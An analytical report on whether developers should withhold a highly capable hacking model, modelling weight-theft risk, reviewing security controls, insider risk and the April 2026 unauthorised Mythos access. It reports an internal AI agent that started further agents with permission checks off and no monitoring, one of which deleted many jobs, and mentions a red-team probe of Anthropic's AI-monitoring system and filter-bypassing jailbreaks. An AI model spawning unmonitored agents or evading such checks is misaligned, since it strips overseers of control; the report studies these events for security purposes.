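A hold may also make theft more likely, because a developer that announces a model is too dangerous to sell tells intelligence services which files to look for. But a release can attract the same attention. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it advertised Mythos as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. To avoid attention, a developer would have to keep quiet about the model whether it held or released it, and then it could hardly recruit partners to use it for defence.

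Anthropic gave a better reason in its August report. An attacker who wants a model's answers without its safeguards can try false accounts, distillation or a customer account whose records the developer does not keep. Stricter customer checks, defences against distillation and longer storage of records make these methods harder. Stealing the weights then becomes more attractive by comparison, even if it is no easier. A hold increases the incentive to steal more than any filter does, because it closes the public service altogether.

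In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood made a similar point about Chinese efforts to obtain American AI. He called the methods "inherently escalatory" and expected that, at their most extreme, they would involve substantial support from China's national security services.

The record of distillation suggests that restricting access to a model does not automatically lead to theft. ASIS International, citing an investigation by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that American companies tightened access in response to DeepSeek. Chinese users and firms then found other easy ways in, through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. This does not rule out theft by some of them, and during a hold there are no public accounts to resell.

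The incentive to steal the weights also depends on who the thief is. A company that wants to build a cheaper chatbot can get much of what it needs from a public model's answers, but an intelligence service can't get a hacking tool that way if the public model passes hacking requests to a weaker one. Releasing Fable 5 would have done little to satisfy such a service, so withholding it probably did little to make the service want the weights more. Anthropic would have had to sell the model without its cyber safeguards to remove that incentive, which would have given every attacker much of what the thief wanted.

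So *p* and *q* are probably close for a state that already wants the weights, unless the developer uses the hold to reduce the number of copies and of people near them. Closing other routes does create an incentive to steal the weights, but that incentive comes mostly from strong safeguards, which a careful release also needs.

### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one set of weights, show how far a developer can separate releasing a model from releasing its abilities. *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) describes the difference between them as a layer of configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and they pass requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable performs practically as well as Mythos, but in Anthropic's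 tests of offensive hacking tasks, the filters stopped it from making any progress.

Public customers can use the model but not its hacking ability, which Anthropic still reserves for approved defenders. This restriction protects against misuse and distillation but not against theft of the weights. Even the US government's order in June, which led Anthropic to cut off every customer, did not require the company to remove the weights.

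A state that had copied the weights would have been better equipped for hacking than an ordinary defender both before and after the release of 9 June. On 1 September Anthropic again released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). The objection to the April hold, that a thief might be better equipped than most defenders, also applies to this arrangement, which has no end date.

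People who favour holds can reasonably see the arrangement as an improvement. Ordinary customers get help with programming and research, and the developer earns money from the model, so it has less reason to end the restriction on hacking too early. But the public now relies on filters for protection, whereas in April there was no public service to attack. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for Fable will have something close to Mythos until Anthropic notices.

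"Withholding a model" thus means limiting both who may use its dangerous abilities and how many machines and people have access to its weights. In April Anthropic did both to some extent. In June it kept most of the limits on use but gave up much of the limit on access, since a product for the general public needs more servers. Somebody who worries mainly about criminals can be fairly content with that, but anyone more worried about a state stealing the weights should probably consider the June release riskier than the April hold.

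## The case that the developer's security decides how long to hold

Defenders usually fix the flaws that endanger the most people first, so each extra month of withholding a model probably averts less harm than the month before. The risk of theft does not fall in the same way, because a thief can copy the weights as easily in the seventh month as in the first. Eventually, another month of holding adds more expected harm through theft than it removes through repairs. That point comes later for a developer that guards its weights better, so the same person can support a six-month hold at one company and oppose it at another.

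### Where the view comes from

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells its maker privately and publishes the flaw after a fixed time, often 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning behind this practice to a 2008 economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. Secrecy helps only if attackers do not already know the flaw and are slower to rediscover it than the maker is to fix it. Holding back an AI model similarly depends on attackers not getting the model first.

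RAND suggested in its study of model weights that a developer might match its protective measures to each model's assessed risk. Its later work on algorithmic insights leaves organisations to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Neither study discusses how long to withhold a model. But if protection ought to rise with danger, a developer whose protection has fallen behind has to respond, and it could do so by shortening the period in which a theft would do the most harm.

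OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it. For a "Critical" model such as Astra, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company withholds the model. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, though it was at least as worried about models escaping as about thieves stealing them.

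OpenAI's rule requires the company to delay its schedule until its security meets a set standard, whereas under the conditional view a developer sets its schedule according to the security it already has. A developer that could not meet the standard would presumably have to stop work under OpenAI's rule, but the conditional view might favour an early release.

### The formula

The earlier comparison of holding with releasing left the length of the hold open. To find a length, one needs quantities that depend on time:

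- *T* is the length of the hold in years.
- *W* is the harm that would follow from releasing the model now, leaving out theft of the weights.
- *h*(*T*) is the share of *W* that a hold of *T* years averts.
- *r* is the theft rate, the assumed rate per year at which weight theft occurs.
- *P*(*T*) = 1 − *e*^(−*rT*) is the probability that someone steals the weights within *T* years.
- *D* is the harm if someone steals the weights during the hold.
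- *D*′ is the harm if someone steals them after release.

A hold averts *W*·*h*(*T*) of the harm from release. If theft is equally likely either way, the hold adds only the difference between the two harms from theft, as in the earlier comparison (where *D*′ was called *E*). It is therefore better when

*W*·*h*(*T*) > *P*(*T*)·(*D* − *D*′)

Thefts after *T* years drop out, because by then the model is on sale in both cases.

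The theft rate can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. A rate of 0.1 means a 10% chance of theft within a year, a rate of 0.5 means 39%, and a rate of 1.2 means 70%. An 80% chance of keeping a state out for two years corresponds to a rate of about 0.11. The rates of independent routes add up, so if bribery has a rate of 0.2 and hacking a rate of 0.3, the total is 0.5. Commey makes the same point about the different ways of obtaining a substitute model.

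If *W*·*h*(*T*) is greater than *D* − *D*′, no theft rate can make the hold a mistake, because *P*(*T*) cannot exceed 1. Even if a state certainly had the weights, the hold would still be better because it would prevent more harm by everybody else. Commey's model has a similar exception. If release would enable enough misuse by opportunistic attackers, restriction remains better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

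### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. Let *W* be 100, *D* 150 and *D*′ 50, and suppose a six-month hold (*T* = 0.5) averts 40% of the harm from release. The benefit is then 40. A theft does 100 more harm during the hold than after release, so the expected extra harm is 100 times the probability of theft.

| Theft rate per year | Chance of theft in six months | Expected cost of the hold | Benefit minus cost |
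|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 4.9 | 35.1 |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| 1.2 | 45.1% | 45.1 | −5.1 |

A six-month hold breaks even when the chance of theft during it is 40%, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.02 per year, or a 64% chance of theft within a year. On these numbers, security would have to be very poor before the hold did more harm than good.

Thieves can also steal a released model. Setting *D*′ to 0 ignores this and counts the full 150 against the hold for every theft, which gives a much lower break-even rate, about 0.62.

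*D*′ really is zero for one kind of release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. As RAND points out, securing particular copies then has no value, because nobody needs to steal them. But *W* would be much larger, since every attacker could remove the safeguards.

### When the hold changes the theft rate

If withholding a model changes the theft rate, the probability of theft must be estimated separately for a hold and for a release. The harm due to the hold is then the expected harm from theft if the model is withheld minus the expected harm from theft if it is released.

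Suppose the theft rate would be 0.5 a year if the developer released the model. Over six months, theft would then do 11.1 of expected harm (22.1% of 50). If holding the model halves the rate to 0.25, expected harm from theft is 17.6, only 6.6 more than under release. If holding it doubles the rate to 1.0, expected harm is 59.0, which is 48.0 more than under release and exceeds the hold's benefit of 40. The added harm equals the benefit when the rate under the hold is about 0.83.

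A hold can be worthwhile even at a rate of 1.0. If release would have left the rate at 1.0 too, the hold would cost 39.3 and still be just worthwhile. The hold fails in the example because the rate rises from 0.5 to 1.0. A developer should therefore consider how the hold affects its security as well as how good that security is.

### The best length

To compare holds of different lengths, one has to assume how the benefit of repairs grows. A simple curve that fits the example is

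*h*(*T*) = 0.6(1 − *e*^(−*T*/0.455))

The curve reaches 0.4 at six months, then flattens and never passes 0.6. A ceiling is realistic because some owners will never repair their systems and other companies will build similar models. Just Security expected OpenAI and Google to catch up with Mythos and concluded that restricting Mythos only bought time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window" because the advantage that AI now gives defenders may not last.

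The developer should keep holding the model for as long as the next month's repairs avert more harm than the month's risk of theft adds. At a theft rate of 0.5 under either policy, the first month averts harm of 10.0 and adds 4.1. The seventh month averts 3.3 and adds 3.2, while the eighth averts 2.8 and adds 3.0, so the best length is about seven months.

For other theft rates below 1.32, the best length in years is approximately

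ln(1.32/*r*) / (2.2 − *r*)

| Theft rate per year | Best length of hold | Benefit minus cost at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 15 months | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | about 7 months | 18.1 |
| 1.2 | about 1 month | 0.5 |

Above a rate of 1.32, no hold is worthwhile. At 1.2, even the best hold achieves almost nothing, and holding for more than about ten weeks is worse than releasing at once. A developer in that position would gain far more by improving its security than by choosing the right release date. At 0.5, the exact date matters little, since a six-month hold does nearly as well as a seven-month one.

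Saying that the developer's security decides how long to hold is something of an exaggeration, because the speed of repairs matters too. If defenders worked twice as fast, cutting the 0.455 in the curve to 0.228, the best hold at a theft rate of 0.5 would shorten to about five months and its net benefit would rise from 18 to 32. A company that wants a short and useful hold can therefore spend on helping its partners write patches as well as on guarding the weights.

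### Two more detailed models

Landolt and colleagues modelled repairs in much more detail but left out theft. In their model, an attacker and a defender race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or reverse-engineer a patch that the defender has already shipped.

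With Mythos Preview, the assumed weekly chance of success is 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. At those rates, the attacker would take about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit, and the defender about ten to ship a patch. Better models speed up both sides but don't make users install patches faster. Landolt and colleagues found that giving both sides each new model at once made attacks more frequent and left defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders a head start worked better. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks if two flaws were at stake and 12 weeks if there was only one, whereas models of this class were actually held for nine weeks.

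The attacker in this model has only the previous generation of AI throughout the head start, which amounts to assuming that no theft occurs. The 24 weeks are therefore probably too long for a developer that a state could rob. Over short periods the risk of theft grows by about the same amount each week, so it acts much like the model's weekly penalty for delay, and a higher penalty shortens the best head start. The 24 weeks also depend on guesses. Five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, supplied the chances of success, and Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves. They say their model supports a head start but cannot determine its exact length.

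Commey does allow for attackers who get the capability early, by theft or otherwise. A head start succeeds in Commey's model if a typical chosen defender has protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ* and adversaries find substitutes at a rate *λ*, the probability of success within *T* years is

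*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*T*))

Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 a year for defenders, who therefore take about five months on average, and the same 0.95 as before for adversaries. At these rates, the chance of success is about 33% for a nine-week hold and 60% for a six-month hold, and never exceeds 72% however long the hold. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), a year's hold gives only an 11% chance and a longer one adds almost nothing, so a long hold does not prove that defenders have a real head start.

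The developer's security also matters in Commey's wider comparison of policies, though less directly. The baseline assumes no one-off losses from keeping a model under the developer's control, such as losses from a break-in. Commey then varied those losses and twelve other assumptions across about 2,000 combinations. Keeping the model restricted indefinitely was the best policy in 25.8% of combinations when such losses were low and in 12.7% when they were high. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but the drop is consistent with the simpler formula.

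### What the formula cannot settle

Nobody has measured *r*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted a lack of confirmed public thefts, so there is no past frequency to work from, and nobody has converted RAND's security levels into yearly rates. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists the likelihood of attack at different security levels as an open problem. The security reviews that rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 suggest that the rate for a determined state is not negligible, but they don't include an estimate of it.

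The break-even rate is still useful because a developer does not need to know *r* exactly, only whether it is above or below some threshold. People who disagree about the exact rate may still agree on that. But the developer makes money from release and knows more about its own security than anyone else, so it should not be the only judge. A company with poor security could even cite that as a reason to start selling sooner. Commey warns that a company that profits from exclusive access may instead restrict a model for longer than is good for everyone else.

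A constant rate is also a simplification. It overstates the danger of a short hold if the thief starts planning only after hearing of the model, and may understate it if the thief already has people inside the developer.

The example also keeps *D* fixed, although a later thief would find fewer unrepaired systems. If repairs reduced *D* and *D*′ over time by the same share as *W*, the expected harm from a six-month hold at a theft rate of 1.2 would fall from 45.1 to about 35. The hold would then produce a net gain instead of a net loss, and the break-even theft rate would rise from 1.02 to about 1.42. But *D*′ could fall faster than *D*, because more people can use a public model to make repairs, and the widening difference would count against a long hold.

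It is hard to estimate *h* from the number of repairs. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of the flaws that people discover, according to Just Security, so the harm averted may depend more on which flaws defenders repair than on how many. Just Security adds that Mythos can exploit flaws by itself within minutes or hours, so that percentage may no longer hold.

Rare disasters could matter more than anything else in the calculation. An average harm of 150 from theft might mean 150 every time, or it might mean 50 in 99 cases out of 100 and 10,050 in the remaining one, such as a successful attack on a national power grid. In the second case, doubling the chance of the disaster to 2% would raise *D* to 250 and lower the break-even theft rate from 1.02 to about 0.45. Halving it to 0.5% would lower *D* to 100 and raise the break-even rate to about 3.2. No one can tell from experience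 which of these chances is right, yet they lead to opposite decisions at many plausible theft rates. Release could also cause disasters, which would raise *W*, so the possibility of catastrophe does not automatically favour either policy.

Finally, the developer can lower *r* during the hold, as OpenAI tried to do with Astra. Suppose a developer starts with a theft rate of 1.2 and cuts it to 0.3 after two months, whether or not the model is on sale. The chance of theft over six months is then 26% instead of 45%, and the hold gains 14 instead of losing 5. A developer that expects this improvement should not release after one month, even though one month is the best length if the rate stays at 1.2.

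## How well developers are protected against state attackers

The best length of a hold depends on the theft rate, which nobody knows, but there is some evidence about how hard theft would be. Outside reviewers have rated two developers, one of which has described its own protection in some detail. A few break-ins and internal failures give an idea of how such protection works in practice.

### The December 2026 reviews

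On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Faisal.

Other outlets reported the companies' security level slightly differently. The summary above Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below SL3, while the article itself puts them "at or below" it. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, puts them at the third level or slightly under it. Whether they reach SL3 matters for protection against criminals and insiders, but hardly for protection against states, which SL3 is not meant to stop.

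Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two companies protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against China would take. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. If they need those, they presumably don't know the full range of attackers trying to get in. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, did not give a level, but thought the companies spent too little on security for the dangers they describe and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

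Anthropic disputed the paper's characterisation of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, because an outsider can read a company's policies and interview people but cannot check whether every copy of the weights is behind the controls the policies describe. The outsider may miss good controls that the company keeps quiet about, or weaknesses that only the staff know of, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating.

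Faisal also does not say when the reviews took place, which matters because OpenAI strengthened the protection of Astra's weights in August. The rating may be out of date if the reviews came before then. If they came later, the extra work did not raise the company clearly above SL3.

### Whom Anthropic's protection should stop

Anthropic's objection matters less for state attackers, because the company had already said much the same about itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the appendix on weight security, Anthropic designed its current protections against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. The company calls these protections ASL-3,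 after its own AI Safety Levels, which are separate from RAND's scale.

Anthropic explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders from the scope of its protection, along with states that string together several "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It has not built its protection to stop these attackers and does not claim that it would, though they would not necessarily succeed every time. Faisal reports that the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve it.

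Anthropic's target is therefore roughly SL3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders. A company that met this target in full might still fall slightly short of SL3, which is about where the reviewers placed Anthropic. RAND lacked Anthropic's inside access, so their near agreement makes the rating more believable.

The exclusion concerns states that use new flaws. A state-backed group that sends deceptive emails or exploits outdated software is working much as criminals do, and the same controls should hinder it. But models like Mythos find new flaws quickly and cheaply. An attack that once needed a government's budget may soon be within reach of a good criminal group, and the protection would not cover that group either. Anthropic expects attackers to become more sophisticated faster than its defences mature, according to ai.rud.is. A developer's position on the scale could therefore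 fall even if it kept every control it has today.

Anthropic's protection already excluded state attackers in February, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August the company had built Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, both far better at hacking, but had not extended its protection to cover states. One likely reason is that Anthropic did not base this level of protection on its models' hacking ability. Its policy covers four kinds of catastrophe: sabotage by AI systems, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. The August report has no chapter on hacking and gives it no rating, and no threshold in the policy depends on it.

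In its February report, Anthropic worried about individuals and small groups with limited resources getting help from AI with known chemical and biological weapons. A government with its own weapons scientists would gain little from that help, so it was reasonable to set a security target that did not cover theft by governments. This reasoning fails for a model that can break into well-defended systems, because an intelligence service could use it every day.

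Anthropic also says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. The company cannot inspect its rivals, and the claim makes its own position look better. But the claim is consistent with OpenAI's reported rating and with RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5. Weak security across the industry does not make withholding a model any safer, because a thief who wants that model needs to defeat only the company that has it.

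Government use of a model also doesn't prove that its weights are safe. American agencies use Claude, and Anthropic has a version for them called Claude Gov. Running a model on classified systems protects the documents that officials feed into it and the copy on those machines. It doesn't protect the copies on the company's other servers, and a thief will target whichever copy is easiest to steal. States have also stolen plenty of classified information from each other, so even the controls that governments use for their own secrets don't always prevent theft.

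### The ten controls

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights in the August report. Most are common in large companies that take security seriously.

| Control | How it works | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | The network caps the speed at which data can leave | Copying terabytes quickly |
| Two-party approval | A second person must agree before anyone gets access to the weights | Theft by one employee acting alone |
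| Program allowlist | Machines run only software on an approved list | Running malware or copying tools |
| Hardware security keys | Staff need a physical key to log in | Using a stolen password |
| Device authorisation | Systems accept only computers that the company has approved | Logging in from the thief's own machine |
| Limits on cloud storage locations | Data can go only to approved places in the cloud | Moving the weights to a thief's account |
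| Hourly re-authentication | Powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour | Using a hijacked session for long |
| Network segmentation | Barriers divide the network into separate zones | Getting from an office computer to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Software gathers activity records and flags anything unusual | Staying unnoticed |
| Network source rules | Systems refuse powerful commands from unapproved locations | Using stolen credentials from outside |

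The limit on outgoing data is the easiest protection to quantify. If a model's weights fill four terabytes, a thief could copy them over an uncapped connection of one gigabit per second in about nine hours. To make the copying outlast a nine-week hold, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 735 kilobytes per second. That is practical for a research system that sends out little data. A busy public service sends out far more, so the developer must cap each machine separately or find a way to distinguish answers from weights. The cap also gives the developer time to respond only if someone notices the theft while it is happening.

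Two-party approval can be very strong. If a thief had a 10% chance of corrupting each of two employees, and those chances were independent, the chance of corrupting both would be 1%. Often they aren't independent, because a forged request that convinces the first person will probably convince the second, particularly if they work together and approve such requests every day.

The ten controls also don't amount to ten separate layers of defence in RAND's sense. Hardware keys, device authorisation, hourly re-authentication and network source rules all check, in different ways, that a request comes from the right person in the right place. An employee who decides to steal passes all four, because they already have the key, an authorised laptop and access to an approved network. A hacker who controls that laptop while its owner is logged in may pass most of them as well. This is one reason insiders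 are so hard to stop, and why a system that is excellent at keeping strangers out can still fall far short of SL4.

New flaws are hard to defend against for a different reason. Software enforces most of these rules, so an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in it may be able to disable or bypass a rule. For example, if two people must approve access, an attacker who can take over the machine that checks for their approval can get in without it. Defeating several controls would take several such flaws, which is why Anthropic's exclusion refers to "chains". Few organisations could build such a chain before 2026. A state still could, and would be likely to do so to steal a withheld model.

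According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, stronger controls on the supply chain and less access for employees. Anthropic's list includes segmentation, which is a milder form of isolation, and two-party approval, which limits what a single employee can do. None of the ten items is mainly about suppliers, such as the makers of the chips and of the outside software that the company runs. The list does not cover all of Anthropic's security, however. An earlier Anthropic report, on how the company put its ASL-3 standards into practice, also has sections on audits and on security over the life of its systems.

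The public cannot tell how well the ten controls work, because Anthropic attached caveats to six of them and redacted the caveats without identifying the six. It had good reason to do so, since a published list of exceptions would help a thief. But the caveats could be minor, such as an old system that does not yet support a control, or they could undo most of a control's value. For instance, if the limit on outgoing data excluded the servers that answer customers, it would not protect one of the most widely copied sets of weights.

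How much to trust the rest depends partly on how candid one thinks Anthropic is. The August report moderately reassured thezvi, because the company had disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But that reassurance depended on Anthropic not leaving out the worst.

### Controls in practice

The same report gives examples of protective measures that failed. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company did not notice that these filters were not running on the traffic of outside firms that supply human feedback. The setting that switched the filters off also switched off the record of what they would have caught. The failure shows how a company can wrongly believe that a control is working, although it did not involve model weights.

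In a case closer to the most important systems, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and no monitoring covered any of them. Staff found out because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs, but someone copying weights would be careful not to delete anything. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive machines.

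An outside tester from METR spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has repaired. The system is designed to detect misbehaving models rather than thieves, so the exercise did not test the security of the weights. It does suggest that a capable person with inside access can find gaps that the company has missed. RAND could not make this kind of examination.

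OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about particular controls, but an outside firm has shown one way to break in. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. According to the headline of a Tom's Hardware article linked in the post, the hackers used Claude tools, reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change to it as proof.

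Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the leading developers' secrets. That seems right for research secrets and source code, because a small firm apparently got to some of the code. It follows less directly for weights, because segmentation, two-party approval and limits on outgoing data are meant to stop someone who already controls an employee's account, and Hacktron did not show that it could get past them. But controlling two staff accounts probably brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a spy could have stayed quiet and used the accounts to study who had access to what. The break-in happened before OpenAI tightened its security in August.

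### From a level to a theft rate

A company can be at SL3 for years without losing anything if no state tries to rob it. To get from a security level to the theft rate *r*, one also needs to know how often anyone makes a serious attempt. If serious operations happen at random, at an average of *a* per year, and each has a chance *s* of ending in theft, then

*r* = *a* · *s*

The table uses invented values for both.

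| Serious operations per year | Theft rate if 10% succeed | Theft rate if 30% succeed | Theft rate if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In the worked example, a six-month hold broke even at a rate of about 1.02, which only three of the nine combinations exceed. Over a nine-week hold, the chance of theft ranges from about 1% in the top left corner to about 40% in the bottom right.

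The December ratings are evidence about *s*, and they make it hard to believe that a determined state would fail nearly every time. The left-hand column therefore looks too optimistic for such an attacker. The ratings don't help much in choosing between the other two columns. RAND's scores for individual routes wouldn't settle that choice either, because a complete theft needs several steps to work.

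The number of attempts is even less certain, although the companies evidently expect some. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, who says that countries and big technology companies are now targets "in the same way". Strider has an interest in saying so because it sells protection against spies, but OpenAI has no obvious reason to recruit intelligence officers unless it believes the threat is real.

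Recent discoveries in cryptography have probably raised the number. On 2 December the NSA warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. American authorities added that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet. Even so, states already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and the findings give those states a second reason to break into an AI company. A description of the findings might fit in a few pages, too little data for any limit on outgoing traffic to delay. Spies who broke in to steal it could also keep their access and later use it to go after the weights.

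### The lack of a confirmed theft

No state has publicly been shown to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known confirmed case up to December 2025, and Faisal's account of the December 2026 reviews mentions none either. In April, contractors gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a data-labelling vendor, but they did not get its weights.

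This record would be more informative if it were longer and if thefts usually became public. Suppose five developers each had models worth stealing for three years, for a total of 15 developer-years. If every theft became public, the absence of known thefts would be fairly good evidence that the rate had been below 0.2 thefts a year per developer, because a higher rate would have produced at least one known theft with a probability of more than 95%. If only one theft in five became public, the same record would be equally good evidence only that the rate had been below 1.0, which is almost exactly the rate at which the six-month hold in the example stops being worthwhile.

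Even one in five may be too high. The thief has no reason to announce a success. The developer may not know about the theft, and if it does, it may stay silent to avoid alarming customers and investors. A government that learned of the theft through its own spies might keep quiet to protect them. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock-market listing describes severe cybersecurity risks, but companies write such warnings about what could go wrong, whether or not it already has. American listed companies generally have to tell investors about a serious breach, so once Anthropic's shares are trading, its silence will be slightly better evidence that it has not had one.

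A clean record from 2023 to 2025 is also weak evidence of how hard states will try to steal the next model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only eight months before the December reviews. Until recently, the best models were of modest use to a hacker, and a state that had a way in might sensibly have waited.

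## Insiders, contractors and partners

A state may steal the model through someone who already works with it. An employee with permission to handle the weights already passes most of the controls that keep strangers out. An intelligence service can pay or threaten such a person, put pressure on relatives within its reach, or have its own agent apply for a job. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters most here, because in 2025 the company's policy counted insiders as a "basic" risk only if they had no access to systems that process the weights, which left out the employees best placed to copy them.

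Withholding a model makes the developer's staff, contractors and partners more valuable to spies. They are the only people who can use the model, so a state that wants it has to go through one of them or break in. Once the model is on general sale, anyone can open an account and use it with filters.

Insiders also add to the theft rate *r*. Suppose 50 employees could each access the weights, and each had a 1-in-500 chance per year of copying them for a state. Insiders alone would then add 0.1 a year to *r*. These numbers are invented, but the insider part of the rate grows with the number of people who have access, which a developer can count and reduce.

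### What each group can reach

People often speak of "insiders" as one group, but most of them never come near the weights.

| Group | What its members can normally reach | What a dishonest member could take |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who train, store or serve the model | The weights, or systems that process them | The whole model |
| The developer's other employees | The model's answers, and often code and research notes | Answers and research secrets |
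| Vendors' contractors, who rate answers or test models | The model's answers, through a work platform | Answers |
| Partner organisations that use the model for defence | The model's answers, through the developer's API or a cloud service | Answers |
| Cloud companies that run the model | Machines that hold a copy of the weights | Possibly the whole model, if encryption and access controls fail |

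In April 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were both Glasswing partners and hosts of the model. A programmer at one of these companies who scans code with the model is no closer to its weights than a programmer at a bank who does the same, but an administrator of the machines that run it may be much closer.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought thousands of employees at Glasswing's partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He considered a leak nearly inevitable and expected the danger to grow with each new member. On 2 June, a week before the hold on this class of model ended, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

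Simple arithmetic supports Lindner. If 2,000 people could use the model, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of lending, selling or losing that access during the hold, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. A developer can therefore trust nearly everyone in the programme and still expect some access to be stolen. Such a leak would let outsiders use the model but would not give them its weights.

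Contractors are harder to vet because the developer does not employ them. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models or rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers, and that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of person Anthropic worries about in connection with biological weapons. In a footnote to its August risk report, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. An intelligence service could have done so more easily, without needing to corrupt an existing worker. However, most of the 50,000 were not assigned work involving Mythos Preview, and jobs of this kind do not give access to the weights.

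Attackers can also get in through a supplier's software. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reached the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. A developer would not normally keep its weights on business systems, but a spy may learn from them who works on what, and therefore whom to approach.

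### The Mythos access of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restricted programme on 7 April. On the same day, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model. Bloomberg made this public two weeks later in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

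The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. They showed screenshots to Bloomberg and gave it a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This evidence makes the basic claim much stronger than an anonymous source's word alone would.

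The group had credentials and information that an ordinary outsider lacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used that member's credentials. The group also guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named the addresses of earlier models, a pattern it knew from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that unauthorised users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to security-testing vendors. An API key is a secret string that a program sends in place of a password, so anyone with a copy can use the model under the owner's name.

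Guessing an address should not be enough to get into a restricted system. It presumably worked because the credentials were genuine and nobody had limited them to the models the contractor needed. The group did not have to defeat any of Anthropic's stronger defences.

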